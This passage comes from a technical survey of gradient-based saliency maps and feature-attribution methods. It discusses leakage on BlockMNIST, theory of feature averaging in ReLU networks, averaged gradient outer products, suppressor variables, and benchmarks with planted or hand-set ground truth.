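has a worst-case output of 1 − 2ε, which stays positive up to 0.5. A classifier with a negative margin cannot be the max-margin one when another classifier has a positive margin. This is probably an error in the constants and not in the idea. The gradient of f3 at e_3 is also non-zero only on the third coordinate, so the conclusion of Lemma 1 holds for f3 too. What still needs a proof is that adversarial training leads to a classifier of this kind, and no such proof seems to have appeared.

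The nearest later result is in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024). Its data contain robust features, which are sparse but hard to disturb, and non-robust features, which are dense but easy to disturb. Li and Li prove that standard training of a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones and suppresses the non-robust ones. This result is in the same general direction as the conjecture, but it uses a different data model, and the theorem concerns what the network learns, not where its input gradients point.

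### Later proofs that networks average their features

Theorists who study adversarial attacks have since proved results that resemble Theorem 1, mostly without mentioning saliency maps. Their usual data model has k clusters of points in D dimensions. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the cluster centres are orthogonal or nearly orthogonal. Each cluster corresponds to one position of the signal.

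In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) consider two-layer ReLU networks of any width. They construct a robust network by hand, with the same design as f2. It has one unit per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the unit at zero on all other clusters, so around any point the output responds only to changes in the direction of one centre. They also prove that gradient descent with very small steps, once the training loss is low enough, converges to a network that is accurate but sensitive to the directions of all k centres. A change of length about √(D/k) along a combination of these directions flips this network's prediction, while the robust network withstands changes of length about √D. With D = 10,000 dimensions and k = 100 clusters, these lengths are about 10 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

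The theorem of Frei and colleagues is stronger than Theorem 1 in one respect. With high probability over the training data, it holds for every network that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, whichever one training finds. It extends *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), which proved a similar result only for the training points. But Frei and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to the simplified BlockMNIST, because the centres e_j and −e_j point in opposite directions and so are far from perpendicular.

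Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that each hidden unit of the trained network points towards the average of all the cluster centres in one class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this in a closely related setting. Unlike Theorem 1, their result holds for networks with finitely many units after a finite number of training steps. However, they keep the output weights fixed and require the dimension to be at least of the order of k¹⁰.

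On an input from a positive cluster, every positive unit is active and adds its input weights to the gradient. Those weights contain all the positive centres in nearly equal amounts, so the gradient also highlights the features of other positive clusters. Shah and colleagues call this leakage.

Li and colleagues also looked for averaging outside the theory. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained a two-layer ReLU network on features from an existing ResNet18. The weights aligned about equally with all five classes in a group when the network was trained on only the two group labels, but mainly with one class each when it was trained on all ten labels. This supports averaging only weakly, because the ResNet18 had already learned to separate the ten classes and only the top layers could average them.

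They also prove that gradient descent learns the centres of the cluster data separately if the labels identify each point's cluster. This suggests training a network on BlockMNIST to predict the digit's position as well as its identity, and checking whether the gradients in the null block become small without adversarial training. The theorem does not guarantee this, because its data model is different.

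Changing the activation function can also avoid averaging. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) replace the ReLU with a version raised to a power p greater than 2 and rescaled. They prove that a network with this activation, trained from small initial weights and without adversarial examples, learns to treat the clusters separately and becomes nearly as robust as any classifier can be. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with p = 3 became robust, while an ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer network and a network with tanh activation did not.

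The ten-coordinate example shows why a power helps. The function 2·(x1³ + … + x5³) also returns ±2 on every data point, but its gradient at e_3 is 6 on the third coordinate and zero on the others, because the derivative of x³ is zero at x = 0. Leakage therefore also depends on the architecture, and standard training on data whose signal changes position does not always cause it.

In all of these data models, a linear classifier can separate the two classes almost perfectly by adding up evidence from every position or cluster. The proofs show that ReLU networks often end up behaving much like that linear classifier, even though they could behave differently. The proofs don't cover cases where recognising the signal at any one position takes a strongly non-linear function, as it does for most objects in photographs.

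### Gradients averaged over a dataset

The gradient of f1 at e_3 marks coordinates 1 to 5 and leaves out 6 to 10. This makes it a poor guide to where the signal is in e_3, but it accurately shows where signals occur in the dataset. Researchers who study how networks learn have averaged gradients over many inputs for this second purpose.

The standard tool is the average gradient outer product. For a function f and inputs x_1 to x_N, it is the matrix

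A = (1/N) · Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

where the sum runs over all N inputs. Each diagonal entry is the mean squared gradient of one coordinate. More generally, for any direction v, the number vᵀAv is the average squared rate at which f changes along v. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions in which small changes to the data affect the output most, on average.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, which appeared in Science in 2024, propose that the average gradient outer product records what a network has learned. They found that in trained networks, WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, is close to proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. They also used the average gradient outer product to add feature learning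 to kernel machines, which do not learn features by themselves. Their algorithm trains the model, computes the average gradient outer product, uses it to reweight the inputs, and repeats. These results are good evidence that averaged gradients contain information about which features matter for a task.

The proposed law does not, however, hold for every network. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the law, with a power of 1/L, for linear networks with L layers if the initial weights of neighbouring layers are suitably matched. It also gives a counterexample, the function relu(x1) + relu(x2). A small ReLU network computes this function with W equal to the identity matrix, so WᵀW has no off-diagonal entries. But if the inputs are spread evenly over the four quadrants, the gradients with respect to x1 and x2 are both non-zero a quarter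 of the time, so A has off-diagonal entries of 1/4 and no power of A is proportional to the identity.

For the two classifiers in the worked example, averaged over the ten data points, A is as follows:

| | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entries, coordinates 1 to 5 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Off-diagonal entries among coordinates 1 to 5 | 4 | 0 |
| All entries involving coordinates 6 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal shows that both classifiers respond to the first five coordinates and not to the last five. A single gradient of f2 doesn't show this, because it marks only one coordinate. The off-diagonal entries show how the classifiers differ. The gradient of f1 always marks all five coordinates together, so its matrix has a single important direction, while the matrix for f2 has five separate ones.

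The average therefore shows which coordinates the classifier responds to across the dataset, while a saliency map, like (A), is supposed to be about which coordinates matter for the prediction on one input. The drug-discovery results of Baehrens and colleagues were also averages, so they support using gradients to describe a classifier across a dataset more than to explain a single prediction. Averaged gradients also don't measure how much information a coordinate carries about the label. In the suppressor example, where the best classifier is x1 − x2, both diagonal entries of A equal 1, although x2 is pure noise.

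Someone who sees five bright coordinates in the map at e_3 cannot tell from that map alone whether the signal in that input covers all five or whether the classifier sums over every place where a signal might be. Comparing maps for different inputs helps, because the gradient of f1 is the same at e_1 and e_3 although the signal has moved, while the bright spot in the gradient of f2 moves with the signal.

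## Whether a gradient on an uninformative region is an error

Standard networks trained on BlockMNIST have gradients that mark the square pattern as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues count the marks on the pattern as a violation of assumption (A), and their captions state that the gradients "incorrectly highlight" the null block. The argument for calling this an error runs as follows:

1. The null block carries no information about the label.
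2. Setting all its pixels to zero leaves almost every prediction unchanged.
3. Therefore the network does not use the null block.
4. Therefore a map that marks the null block is misleading.

The first two claims are true of BlockMNIST, but they do not establish the third. Whether the fourth is true depends on how a reader interprets the map.

### An uninformative pattern can still affect the score

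A feature can influence a model without being informative. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a white border added to randomly chosen images. The border is independent of the label, but a model might still be more likely to predict the positive class when it is present. They add that any such reliance reduces accuracy, so a highly accurate model should mostly avoid it.

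This reassurance doesn't carry over to BlockMNIST, where the pattern appears in every image. Let M be the logit for "1" minus the logit for "0", and suppose a network computes

M = D + 3P − 3

where D is the evidence from the digit, and P is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it isn't. On every BlockMNIST image P is 1, so the last two terms cancel and the response to the pattern costs no accuracy at all. Without the pattern, M drops by 3.

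Blanking would reveal this response only on images where the digit evidence is weak. If D = 10, blanking lowers M from 10 to 7. The network predicts "1" both times, and its probability for "1" falls from 0.99995 to 0.9991. Shah and colleagues compared predicted classes, so their check cannot rule out a response to the pattern that is smaller than the margin. Such a response may be why occlusion, which measures changes in the score, also marks the null block.

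### A digit in the null block has to matter

Blanking also replaces one non-digit with another. A network that detects digits in both halves would find none in the pattern or in a black square, so it would pass the check however strongly it responds to a digit in that position.

On many images, every accurate network must react to a digit placed in the null block. If image A has a 0 on top and the null block below, and image B has the null block on top and a 1 below, an accurate network answers "0" for A and "1" for B. Image C has the 0 on top and the 1 below. Putting a 1 in A's null block produces C, and so does putting a 0 in B's. The network's answer for C must differ from its answer for A or its answer for B, so at least one of these insertions changes the predicted class, although the original digit is still there.

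Since A and B can be any two such images, inserting a conflicting digit must change the prediction in at least about half of all cases. This holds for any network with 99.99% accuracy, however it was trained, and for ten digits as well as two. Judged by inserting digits, the network therefore uses the null block as a feature, even if blanking the block has no effect.

The bright null block in a standard network's gradient map shows that small changes to the pixels there move the score. This doesn't mean the gradient correctly marks the places where a digit would make a difference, because a derivative describes small changes and a whole digit is a large one. Robust networks are just as accurate, so a digit in the null block should matter to them too, yet their maps leave that block almost dark.

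The functions f1 and f2 from the simplified dataset differ in the same way. Adding a full negative signal in an empty position lowers both from 2 to 0, but a faint negative signal lowers only f1, whose gradient highlights that position.

### A correct derivative that readers misunderstand

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues come close to granting this. They write that the gradients of standard models "incorporate counterfactual changes in the null block", and that this seems natural in hindsight. They object to how people use the maps. People usually consult a feature attribution to learn which parts of a particular image mattered. If they see digit-like marks over the null block, they can easily conclude that the square pattern was highly relevant.

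On this account, people draw the wrong conclusion from a correct derivative. That is more defensible than calling the gradient incorrect, but Shah and colleagues did not test whether people actually draw that conclusion. It is plausible that they do, given that a current textbook still describes saliency maps as showing where the network is looking. A careful viewer of BlockMNIST might notice that a digit-shaped mark doesn't follow the lines of the pattern, but with a photograph nobody knows in advance what shape to expect.

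The concession also makes it less clear that the bright null block violates (A), whose wording allows two interpretations. If "relevant for model prediction" covers only what is visible in the image, the block violates (A). If it also covers what the network would have predicted with a digit in the other half, the block is relevant and the standard network's map is arguably the better one.

### Absence as evidence

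Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that a model may legitimately base a decision on the absence of a feature. In their example, every positive image has a watermark on its top edge and every negative image has one on its bottom edge. A model could answer "negative" because the top edge has no watermark. An attribution to the empty top edge would then be correct, but a test that accepted only attributions to the bottom edge would reject it.

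BlockMNIST differs from this example because an empty top half does not determine the label. The absence of a 0 is still informative, however. If the four combinations of digit and position are equally likely, knowing that there is no 0 in the top half raises the probability of "1" from 1/2 to 2/3, and knowing that there is no 0 in the bottom half either raises it to 1. A network could therefore answer "1" whenever it finds no 0 in either half. For an image with a 1 at the bottom, the lack of a 0 at the top would then be part of the basis for the answer, although the specific pattern there would be irrelevant.

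Blanking cannot detect this use either, because a black square contains no 0. The way to test whether a network uses an absence is to insert the missing thing, and *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on that test. By this definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept for a given input if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. The paper shows by construction that networks can do this. The neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and a positive input from elsewhere to keep it active when the concept is missing. The paper's motivating example is a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts.

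Hesse and colleagues also built a small network by hand, modelled on a motion detector in fruit flies. One of its outputs rises with left-to-right motion and falls with right-to-left motion. When the input contains only left-to-right motion, a standard attribution shows that motion but not the role of the missing right-to-left motion. They explain that attribution methods, by construction, highlight only features present in the input.

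This explanation fits some methods better than others. For a neuron that computes a − b, where concept a is present (a = 1) and concept b is absent (b = 0), gradient × input gives (1, 0). Occlusion with zeros gives the same result because there is no b to remove. The plain gradient is (1, −1), so it marks the absent concept. It would miss b if the unit detecting b had zero gradient, as each term of f2 does when its coordinate is empty. A bright null block can therefore be a sign that the network uses an absence, but the network may also use one when the block is dark.

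Hesse and colleagues propose computing the attribution for a class on images of other classes, where the missing concept occurs. On BlockMNIST, that would mean computing the attribution for the "1" logit on images with a 0 on top and looking for negative values on the 0. They warn that noise can also produce negative values, so these alone do not prove that the network encodes an absence.

However, their definition is easy to satisfy. Whenever inserting a 0 changes the answer from "1" to "0", the margin M must fall. By the argument about images A, B and C, every accurate network must therefore encode an absence somewhere in its margin, whether or not its gradients leak. The definition is more useful when applied to a single logit. A 0 in the null block might raise the logit for "0" and leave the logit for "1" unchanged, in which case only the difference between the two logits encodes the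 absence.

### The joint effective region

To avoid rejecting correct attributions, Zhou and colleagues judge a map against a larger area than the one that holds the signal. They plant changes in a dataset, such as watermarks, and call the pixels that a change alters in a given image its effective region. The joint effective region is the union of these regions over all the planted changes in the dataset, including the ones absent from the image at hand. They also make the original image content uninformative by assigning the labels at random, so that only the planted changes can explain high accuracy. Their measure is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region:

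Attr% = Σ |s_i| over pixels in the region / Σ |s_i| over all pixels

where s_i is the attribution of pixel i. For a near-perfect model this share should be close to 1.

Taking the union avoids a flaw that Zhou and colleagues criticise in two earlier benchmarks, which count only the change that belongs to the target class. They point to a related problem in one of these benchmarks, where dogs were pasted onto backgrounds that matched the label and only attributions to the background counted as correct. A background with a dog-shaped hole still reveals that the object is a dog, so a map that traces the outline does not prove that the network ignored the dog.

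Almost any map would score well on this criterion for BlockMNIST, because digits occur in both halves of the image and the joint effective region therefore covers both, apart from the margins around the digits. A map with all its brightness on the square pattern would score about as well as one with all its brightness on the digit. Zhou and colleagues note that a region covering the entire image gives a share of 1 automatically.

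The criterion can rule out more maps on the simplified dataset, because half of the blocks never hold a signal and a map that marked them would fail. But f1 and f2 both score 1, although one marks five positions and the other marks only the signal. Any other way of dividing the attribution among the five positions would also score 1. This limits what a pass means, but it isn't a mistake, since Zhou and colleagues offer their criteria as necessary conditions. The joint effective region identifies where a model *may* have found evidence, but not whether this particular network used the absence of a digit in the null block.

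### Reliance on the pattern itself

Yang and colleagues argued in 2024 that leakage occurs when a model "wrongly attributes importance to irrelevant but persistent features" to become more accurate, and they took the same view in a 2026 paper. If they are right, the gradient map accurately shows an error in the network.

The appeal to accuracy is hard to accept because the pattern at most indicates which half holds the digit, and the digit itself already shows that. BlockMNIST-Top also counts against this account, since the pattern is at least as persistent there, yet the gradients of standard networks do not highlight it.

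Both papers use Integrated Gradients, which may have made the pattern look more important than it is. The leakage score uses a black baseline, so within the null block only the lines of the pattern can receive nonzero attribution. If a network were sensitive to digit shapes there but not to the pattern itself, the plain gradient would show something like a digit, while Integrated Gradients would show pieces of the pattern wherever its lines crossed that shape. A viewer would naturally conclude from those pieces that the network relies on the pattern.

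One detail of the 2026 method does favour the claim that networks rely on the pattern. The algorithm compares the network's output on a cleaned image with its output on the original, and it edits weights only while the difference exceeds a set target. If it ran on BlockMNIST as written, cleaning away the pattern must have changed the output on at least one image. A response like 3P in the earlier formula would change the output without changing the predicted classes. Testing for reliance requires measuring this difference in output, but the BlockMNIST results do not include it, so the claim is unproven.

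### Measurements that would separate these accounts

The direct test is to leave the digit in place, replace the contents of the null block, and record the logits. The table gives the expected change in M (the logit for "1" minus the logit for "0") on images of a 1 for three idealised networks. Real networks could combine all three behaviours.

| New content of the null block | Network that responds to the pattern | Network that adds up digit evidence from both halves | Network that answers "1" unless it finds a 0 |
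|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Changes | Little or no change | No change |
| Random noise | Changes | Small changes in either direction | No change |
| A different line pattern | Changes | Small, unless it resembles a digit | No change, unless it resembles a 0 |
| Another 1 | Changes, from losing the pattern and gaining a digit | Rises | No change |
| A 0 | Changes, for the same two reasons | Falls | Falls |

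The first three replacements test Yang and colleagues' claim because none of them inserts a digit. Noise and a different pattern are useful alongside black because an empty block never occurs in training, so if black were the only replacement, a change in the logits might only be a reaction to an unfamiliar image. Adding a second 1, unlike adding a conflicting digit, distinguishes a network that sums evidence from one that relies on an absence.

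Counting changed predictions would reveal little for the conflicting digit, because at least half of them must change anyway. Fading the 0 in gradually would be more informative. If the gradients are a fair guide, a standard network's margin should start changing immediately, while a robust network's margin should stay nearly level at first, like f2.

Both logits need to be recorded, not just their difference. Shah and colleagues drew their maps from the logit of the predicted class, but the softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If a network added the same function of the null block to both logits, the block would be bright in the map but would not affect any probability. Comparing the gradient of one logit with the gradient of M would show how much of the leakage has no effect on the probabilities.

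Nobody appears to have published these replacements on BlockMNIST. In the nearest test, Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the half where it never appeared in training, but this changed both blocks at once, and they reported only accuracy. Their code and datasets are public and the networks are small, so the experiment would be easy to run. It could show whether a standard network responds to the pattern, to possible digits or to the absence of a 0. It could not settle whether a map should mark a place where a digit would have mattered, because that depends on whether the reader wants to know what this image contains or what would have changed the network's answer.

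## Datasets and networks built so that the features used are known

BlockMNIST's design determines which half of each image carries the information about the label, but not what a network does with either half. Likewise, the designer of any dataset with a planted feature knows that the feature predicts the label, but a trained network may predict the label from something else.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on only two images. One shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top-left edge, and the other shows a round object in the centre and another at the lower-right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the edge objects. When shown only the central objects, it got one of the two right, so it gave the same answer to both. They conclude that it had learned to ignore the centre. A map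 that marked only the edge objects would describe this network well, but a benchmark that counted all the planted objects as ground truth would give that map a lower score.

Two images are weak evidence, and the predicted classes do not show whether the central objects changed the logits. However, it is well established that many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while relying on different information. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001.

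A network can also use more features than its designer intended. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark with dogs on matching backgrounds and counted only the background as correct, because the network was accurate on backgrounds alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found it accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. They similarly criticize *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), which argues that a foreground object correlated with the label should receive high attribution. If the background already predicts the label perfectly, a network can rely on it and ignore the object. Yang and Kim did test what their networks relied on, but with images unlike those in training, so a network might have failed only because the images were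 unfamiliar. The same objection applies to the two-image example.

### Labels that only an artefact can predict

Zhou and colleagues close this gap by making the original content of the images useless. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, according to the new label. A classifier that does not use the artefact can at best recover the original label perfectly, and it is then right with probability r. If r is below one half, it does better by always answering the opposite. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

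max(r, 1 − r)

and any higher accuracy has to come from the artefact. At r = 0.5, the bound is 50%. A network can still memorise the random labels of its training images, but this does not help it on new ones.

On a finite test set, a classifier can beat the bound by luck, but it is very unlikely to beat it by much. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, the chance of guessing at least 95% of them correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

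The main experiment used 1,200 Flickr photographs of each of several bird species, chosen because a classifier easily confuses them. One hundred ResNet-34 networks were trained from random initial weights, each to separate one pair of species with completely random labels. Images in one class carried one of five artefacts: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a vertical stripe with shifted hues, a stripe of pixel noise, or a watermark reading "IMG" and four digits. Test accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs. For these networks, the experiment measured how much of each map's total attribution fell in the region that the artefact could alter.

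None of five attribution methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A map that ignored the network would place 40% there. On average, SHAP gave a pixel inside the region about three times as much attribution as a pixel outside. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The version in this experiment estimates these shares by averaging gradients, so the best method was related to the plain gradient.

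The plain gradient was one of the other four methods. Zhou and colleagues plot its results without giving averages. For every method except SHAP on watermarks, including the gradient, the share of attribution in the region rose only slightly or erratically as a network's accuracy rose during training, even though the network must have been relying more on the artefact. Making the artefact more visible did not consistently raise the share either. All the methods often marked a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because the network detects watermarks and outputs "negative" by default when it finds none.

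These results add to the BlockMNIST findings because the attribution outside the correct region fell where no image ever carried a signal, which is not feature leakage as Shah and colleagues define it. The watermark moved around within a rectangle, but the whole rectangle counted as correct, and the other artefacts had fixed places. Gradients that spread to positions where other images carry their signal would therefore not have lowered the score. Shah and colleagues' theorem does not rule out attribution where no image carries a signal, because it covers only very weak noise in those places.

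The measure is also stricter than assumption (A), which concerns only the ranking of pixels. Suppose the region covers 5% of the image and the gradient at every pixel inside it is ten times as large as at any pixel outside. The ranking is then perfect, but only 34% of the total attribution falls in the region, because far more pixels lie outside it. A map with a low share is diffuse, but its brightest pixels may still be in the right place.

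In a further 120 runs, r varied from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds also predicted the label to some degree. The artefact then has no single correct share, but the Shapley value sets a lower limit. For a perfect classifier, adding the artefact first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it after the birds raises accuracy from at most r to 1. The average of the two gains is at least (1.5 − r)/2. Since the total gain is 0.5, the artefact's share is at least 1.5 − r, which is 100% at r = 0.5 and 70% at r = 0.8. With watermarks, the artefact's share under SHAP fell as r rose. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on images that carried the watermark. With the other four artefacts, no method showed this pattern.

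Zhou and colleagues applied the same method to text. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. A network with an attention mechanism, which weights the words before combining them, was more than 97% accurate. The articles were the only informative words, but they received 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the text. Diffuse attributions therefore also occur with methods other than gradients and data other than images.

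They say that features outside the region "absolutely cannot contribute to the high performance". This is too strong for some of their artefacts. Comparing the centre with the edges helps to tell a darkened centre from a photograph that was dark to begin with. The edges carry no information about the random label by themselves, but using them with the centre can make a network more accurate. They are therefore suppressors, like x2 in the classifier x1 − x2.

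### Benchmarks that contain suppressors on purpose

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* works out how bright a suppressor can become. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) The paper keeps x1 as the label plus noise and x2 as noise alone, but lets the two noises have different standard deviations, s1 and s2, and a correlation c. The best classifier is linear, and its weights have the ratio

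w2 / w1 = −c · s1 / s2

The input gradient equals these weights, so the suppressor appears brighter than the other feature whenever |c|·s1 exceeds s2. With c = 0.8, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5, the values in one of the paper's illustrations, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the other feature's is −1.01. If s1 is three times s2 and c is 0.9, the ratio is −2.7. Keeping only the top-ranked features therefore does not remove suppressors.

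The paper derives similar formulas for about a dozen other methods. SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input) and counterfactual explanations all assign x2 nonzero importance. So does a common test of whether an attribution is faithful, which measures the loss of accuracy when a feature is removed. The few methods that assign x2 exactly zero, such as the activation pattern, all use statistics of the data. The function x1 − x2 is the same whether x2 is pure noise or a second source of information, so a method that uses only the function cannot distinguish the two cases.

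Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, take the question to trained non-linear networks. They made sets of 40,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels, in which the label depends on T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four squares. There are four tasks:

- A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- The same two shapes, multiplied into the background.
- A T or an L at a random position and rotation.
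- Both shapes in every image, each brighter or darker than the background, where the label depends on whether the two match.

The background is white noise, the same kind of noise after heavy smoothing, or a photograph. Smoothing creates the suppressors by making neighbouring pixels similar, so a classifier can use a pixel beside the shape to estimate the background under the shape and subtract it.

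Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods, including the plain gradient, on a linear model, a four-layer MLP and a small convolutional network. In most cases, the maps matched the shapes less well with smoothed noise than with white noise. With smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which finds edges without using any network, beat nearly all the methods when the shape moved and when both shapes were present. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed to handle suppressors, did well on the linear task but not on most of the others. The plain gradient's scores are plotted in the appendix. Clark and colleagues name no best method and describe the results as fairly similar across methods within most settings, so the gradient probably shares the general weakness.

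It is less certain how much of the decline is due to suppressors. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the signal for each background so that the networks would learn the task. The clearest decline came with moving shapes, where they reduced the weight of the signal from 0.575 to 0.375 when they switched to smoothed noise, so the fainter shape could account for part of the decline. In this task, they also counted only the shape's current position as correct, so a network with leaking gradients would score badly even without suppressors. In the tasks with fixed positions, they counted both positions as correct, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

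The scores also don't separate errors in the map from differences in which pixels the network uses. Clark and colleagues define the correct pixels from the data and acknowledge that a network may use only some of them. Their MLPs and convolutional networks often produced very different maps at similar accuracy, which could mean that the maps are unreliable or that the networks work differently. Suppressors make the problem worse, because a network that subtracts the background does use the pixels beside the shape, and a map that correctly highlights them scores lower.

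These benchmarks therefore test whether a map finds discriminative features rather than the features the model uses. That is the right test for some purposes. Haufe and colleagues point out that changing a suppressor in the real world may have no effect on the outcome of interest, even though it changes the model's output, so a doctor or engineer who acted on a map that highlights suppressors could waste the effort. The benchmarks are still in use. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests methods on XAI-TRIS and on brain scans with artificial lesions and realistic background anatomy.

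### Cutting the connections

Researchers can find attributions that are wrong about the network itself by preventing part of the image from affecting the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) did this in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* with two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. They arranged photographs in two-by-two grids, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

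An earlier test, the grid pointing game, passes the whole grid through the network and measures how much of the positive attribution for a class falls in the cell with that class. A uniform map would score 25%, and the gradient methods did little better at the input pixels.

The other cells can affect the score, so this might not be a failure of the maps. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering parts of one dog changed the score for the other breed. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version in which each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. The other three cells then have no path to the output, so any attribution to them must be wrong. They also put a second photograph of the target class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class.

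The gradient methods were almost perfect here. They could hardly fail, because the chain rule gives a derivative of zero for any pixel with no path to the output. But Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the target class, although only one could influence the score. It averages gradients over a whole feature map, which discards the information about which cell mattered.

The plain gradient never marks a pixel that is disconnected from the output. This advantage over Grad-CAM is small, because in an ordinary classifier almost every pixel is connected, including those in BlockMNIST's null block. The cut-connection test also cannot show which pixels within the correct cell matter, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

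The poor result on the connected grid also needs qualifying, because the score counts only positive values. The usual saliency map ignores signs, so it includes the negative values as well.

Blurring the attributions helped in some cases. With a wide enough blur, Integrated Gradients computed at the input matched the correct cell better than Grad-CAM did at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM usually works best. Blurring gradient × input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which re-centres the values between layers and so scrambles the signs of individual contributions. The benefit also disappeared when they added batch normalisation to VGG11. The same attribution method can therefore succeed or fail because of a design choice that has little to do with which features the network uses.

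### Setting every weight by hand

Zhang and colleagues set every weight by hand instead of training their networks, so they know what each network computes on any input. One network, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, counts the white pixels in an image and returns the remainder after dividing the count by a fixed number, 30 by default. Another finds which of several colours covers the most pixels. Its images contain four patches, each a different colour, on a dark grey background with the value 20 in all three colour channels.

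The colour network has to recognise exact values using only ReLUs. For whole numbers x, the expression

G_i(x) = relu(relu(x − i) − relu(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference G_(N−1)(x) − G_N(x) is therefore 1 only when x = N. Three such detectors, one per colour channel, recognise a colour, and later layers add up the matching pixels. Each pixel of the winning colour counts as +1 in the ground truth, each pixel of another patch colour as −1, and the background as 0. The negative values reflect the softmax, since more pixels of a rival colour lower the winner's probability.

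Each attribution map gets an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (the extent to which the map covers those pixels). A method fails if its F1 score is below 0.5.

| Method | Result in the colour network |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline equal to the background | Passes |
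| Occlusion, black replacement | Fails |
| Occlusion, replacement equal to the background | Passes |
| DeepSHAP, ignoring signs | Passes |
| DeepSHAP, positive or negative pixels separately | Fails |
| Grad-CAM, positive pixels only, with a blurred ground truth | Passes |

The black baseline fails because of extra channels that Zhang and colleagues added to imitate trained networks, which can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. These channels respond to any colour that is neither a patch colour nor the background, and they feed random values into the count. Black triggers them even though it looks almost the same as the dark grey background. In the white-pixel network, where the background is black, Integrated Gradients was close to perfect. Because nobody knows the right baseline for an ordinary photograph, the failure is more relevant to practice than the success.

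The extra channels also affected tests that judge a map by changing pixels and watching the output. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by their agreement with the ground truth and compared this with the ranking from Insertion, a test that adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance. The rank correlation was 0.42 without the extra channels and 0.02 with them. For Deletion, which removes pixels, the correlation was 0.61 without the extra channels and 0.47 with them.

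They did not test the plain gradient, but its result can be worked out from the formula. Each detector rises linearly from 0 at N − 1 to 1 at N, then falls linearly to 0 at N + 1. A matching pixel's input is at this peak, where no derivative exists. Common software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so backpropagation returns 1. For the count of one colour, the gradient map would probably mark the right pixels, but its positive sign would be misleading. It suggests that a slightly higher value would raise the score, when any small change lowers it.

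Even when every weight is known, the ground truth depends on what "used" means. Zhang and colleagues give background pixels zero relevance because the network does not count them. But painting a background pixel red would add one to the count of red pixels, just as removing a red pixel would subtract one. If "used" includes the effect of adding a coloured pixel, every background pixel is as relevant as the coloured ones. The null block of BlockMNIST has the same ambiguity.

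### A computer with known wiring

Hand-built classifiers are simple compared with most systems that people want explained. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) used a real machine, the Atari 2600 games console. They wrote two programs that reproduce its processor, memory and graphics chip. In tests on 64 games, the programs' memory contents and every pixel on the screen were identical to those of an existing emulator.

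Maier and colleagues follow Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor of the kind used in the Atari. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip works. Jonas and Kording could not use gradient methods, because digital logic changes in discrete steps and has no useful derivatives. Maier and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator, so the program computes the exact value in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth substitute in the backward pass.

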